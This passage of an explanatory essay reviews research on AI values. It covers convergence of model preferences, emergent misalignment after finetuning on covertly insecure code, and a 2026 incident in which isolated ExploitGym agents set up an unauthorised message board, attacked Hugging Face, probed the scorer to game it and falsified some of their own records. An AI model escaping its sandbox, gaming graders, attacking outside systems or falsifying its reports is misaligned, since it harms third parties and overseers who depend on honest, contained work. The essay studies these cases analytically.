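However, an unintended preference is not necessarily foreign to humans. Boredom with sorting words, a fondness for reflective essays and a reluctance to give bad news are easy to find in people and their writing. The researchers had no human group for comparison and no access to models from before the later stages of training, so they could not tell how much the preferences differ from ours or where they came from. The models did write essays about stillness more often than a person would without being very fond of them.

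### Do more capable models want the same things?

If intelligence pushed every agent towards the same values, more capable models should agree more, and to some extent they do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more similar as the models improved, and they suspect this is because the models share much of their training text. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, two models' rankings of question types typically had a correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

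The models agreed less when they had more to do. For work tasks from different industries, the correlation between two models was typically 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs hardly agreed at all. When the researchers gave the models free time and a computer with web access, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Knowing But Not Doing*, which found that models' stated values matched almost perfectly, far more closely than people's do, but that the models often did not act on them.

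It is less clear whether the models are converging on human values. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the moral judgements of a model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, were about 21 per cent closer to people's. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model nearly a thousand times as large. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), however, found that the most capable models clustered around a single extreme profile of values, at distances of 0.536 to 1.505 from the human average. Less capable models were scattered over three profiles, at distances of 0.410 to 1.146.

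These findings are compatible, since a model might judge moral dilemmas much as people do and still give unusual weight to some broader value. A model's values aren't foreign just because they differ from the human average, since most people's do too. Both studies found more variation among smaller models, so there is better evidence that models converge with each other than that they converge on human values.

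*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* found that models trained to reason at length before answering were closer to human moral judgements than other models, especially when they were small. Developers train such models heavily with reinforcement learning, which might be expected to pull them away from human patterns because it rewards results rather than resemblance to human writing. The finding is weak evidence against that expectation, because reasoning models differ from others in more than one respect, and the reasoning itself may have helped regardless of how it was trained. Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning would be more informative.

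None of this tests whether intelligence alone leads to particular values. The models were trained on much of the same text by developers with many of the same aims, and either could explain why the models agree. A test would need equally capable systems trained on very different material, including some trained without any human writing.

### A familiar kind of bad character

Small amounts of extra training can change a model's values more than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. In about 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of these questions, the model said, for example, that AIs should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice. The original model never did this on the same questions. The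 effect appeared in several models and was strongest in GPT-4o and one version of Qwen, a Chinese model.

The code alone did not cause the change. The same kind of training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have been influenced by the sort of assistant the original examples implied, one that would secretly sabotage a user's program. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, later supported this explanation by identifying a pattern of activity inside the model, associated with a "toxic persona", that could make it behave this way. Wang and colleagues also note that much recent work explains models' behaviour by the character they are imitating.

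On this explanation, the new values are familiar from human writing, which is full of villains who deceive people and want to enslave them. A model trained on that writing can imitate such a villain. A machine with foreign values would have had no particular reason to become cruel to humans after learning to write bad code. The model also played the villain inconsistently, since most of its answers were still normal.

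Developers can also use training to shift a model's stated preferences in a direction they choose. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model simulate a citizens' assembly with member profiles drawn from the US census, then trained a small Llama model to answer as the assembly had voted. The Llama model's agreement with the assembly on questions outside its training set rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The share of open questions on which it named the option it ranked highest fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent.

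Both experiments show that developers can change what a model says it values without retraining it from scratch. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which would be harder to defend if every change of values destroyed a model's abilities. But the new values were all ones the model could have learned about from people, and the thesis covers a much wider range.

### The attack on Hugging Face

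In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in breaking into software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated ended up on a message board that some of them had set up without permission. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

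Three outside researchers investigated the agents' behaviour, two of them from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. The agents had little need of the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had found the flag in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had built no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

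An interest in the scorer is compatible with many final goals.

| What an agent might want for its own sake | Why it would study the scorer |
|---|---|
| A high score | The scorer decides the score |
| To complete the task it was given | It takes a pass to mean that the task is complete |
| Its developers' approval | It expects good results to win approval |
| To find things out | The scorer is a puzzle it has not solved |

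Some details seem to favour one explanation over another, but each can be read another way. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group, which is odd for an agent that wants only its own score. But agents sometimes did this when they believed they had already seen the flag and would be disqualified anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Other agents may have had no view about the scorer at all, since one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, directly or through others.

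The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, but these are imperfect evidence of motive. The agents had been researching how to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified material, though only on a small scale. The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, and METR warns that these agents were often unreliable. Even an unfalsified record shows only what an agent wrote before it acted, which may not be what made it act.

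The conduct is familiar from human exams. Candidates who can't answer a question sometimes try to find out how the examiner will mark it, and some cheat together. But an agent that wanted the score for its own sake would resemble Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser.

An experiment could separate some of the possible motives, much as the passable wall did in CoinRun. Researchers could convince an agent that it had already passed and that nobody would look at its work again, while the task remained unsolved. An agent that wanted only the score would have no reason to continue. One that wanted to solve the task would carry on. A merely curious agent might also carry on, until the researchers gave it a more interesting puzzle.
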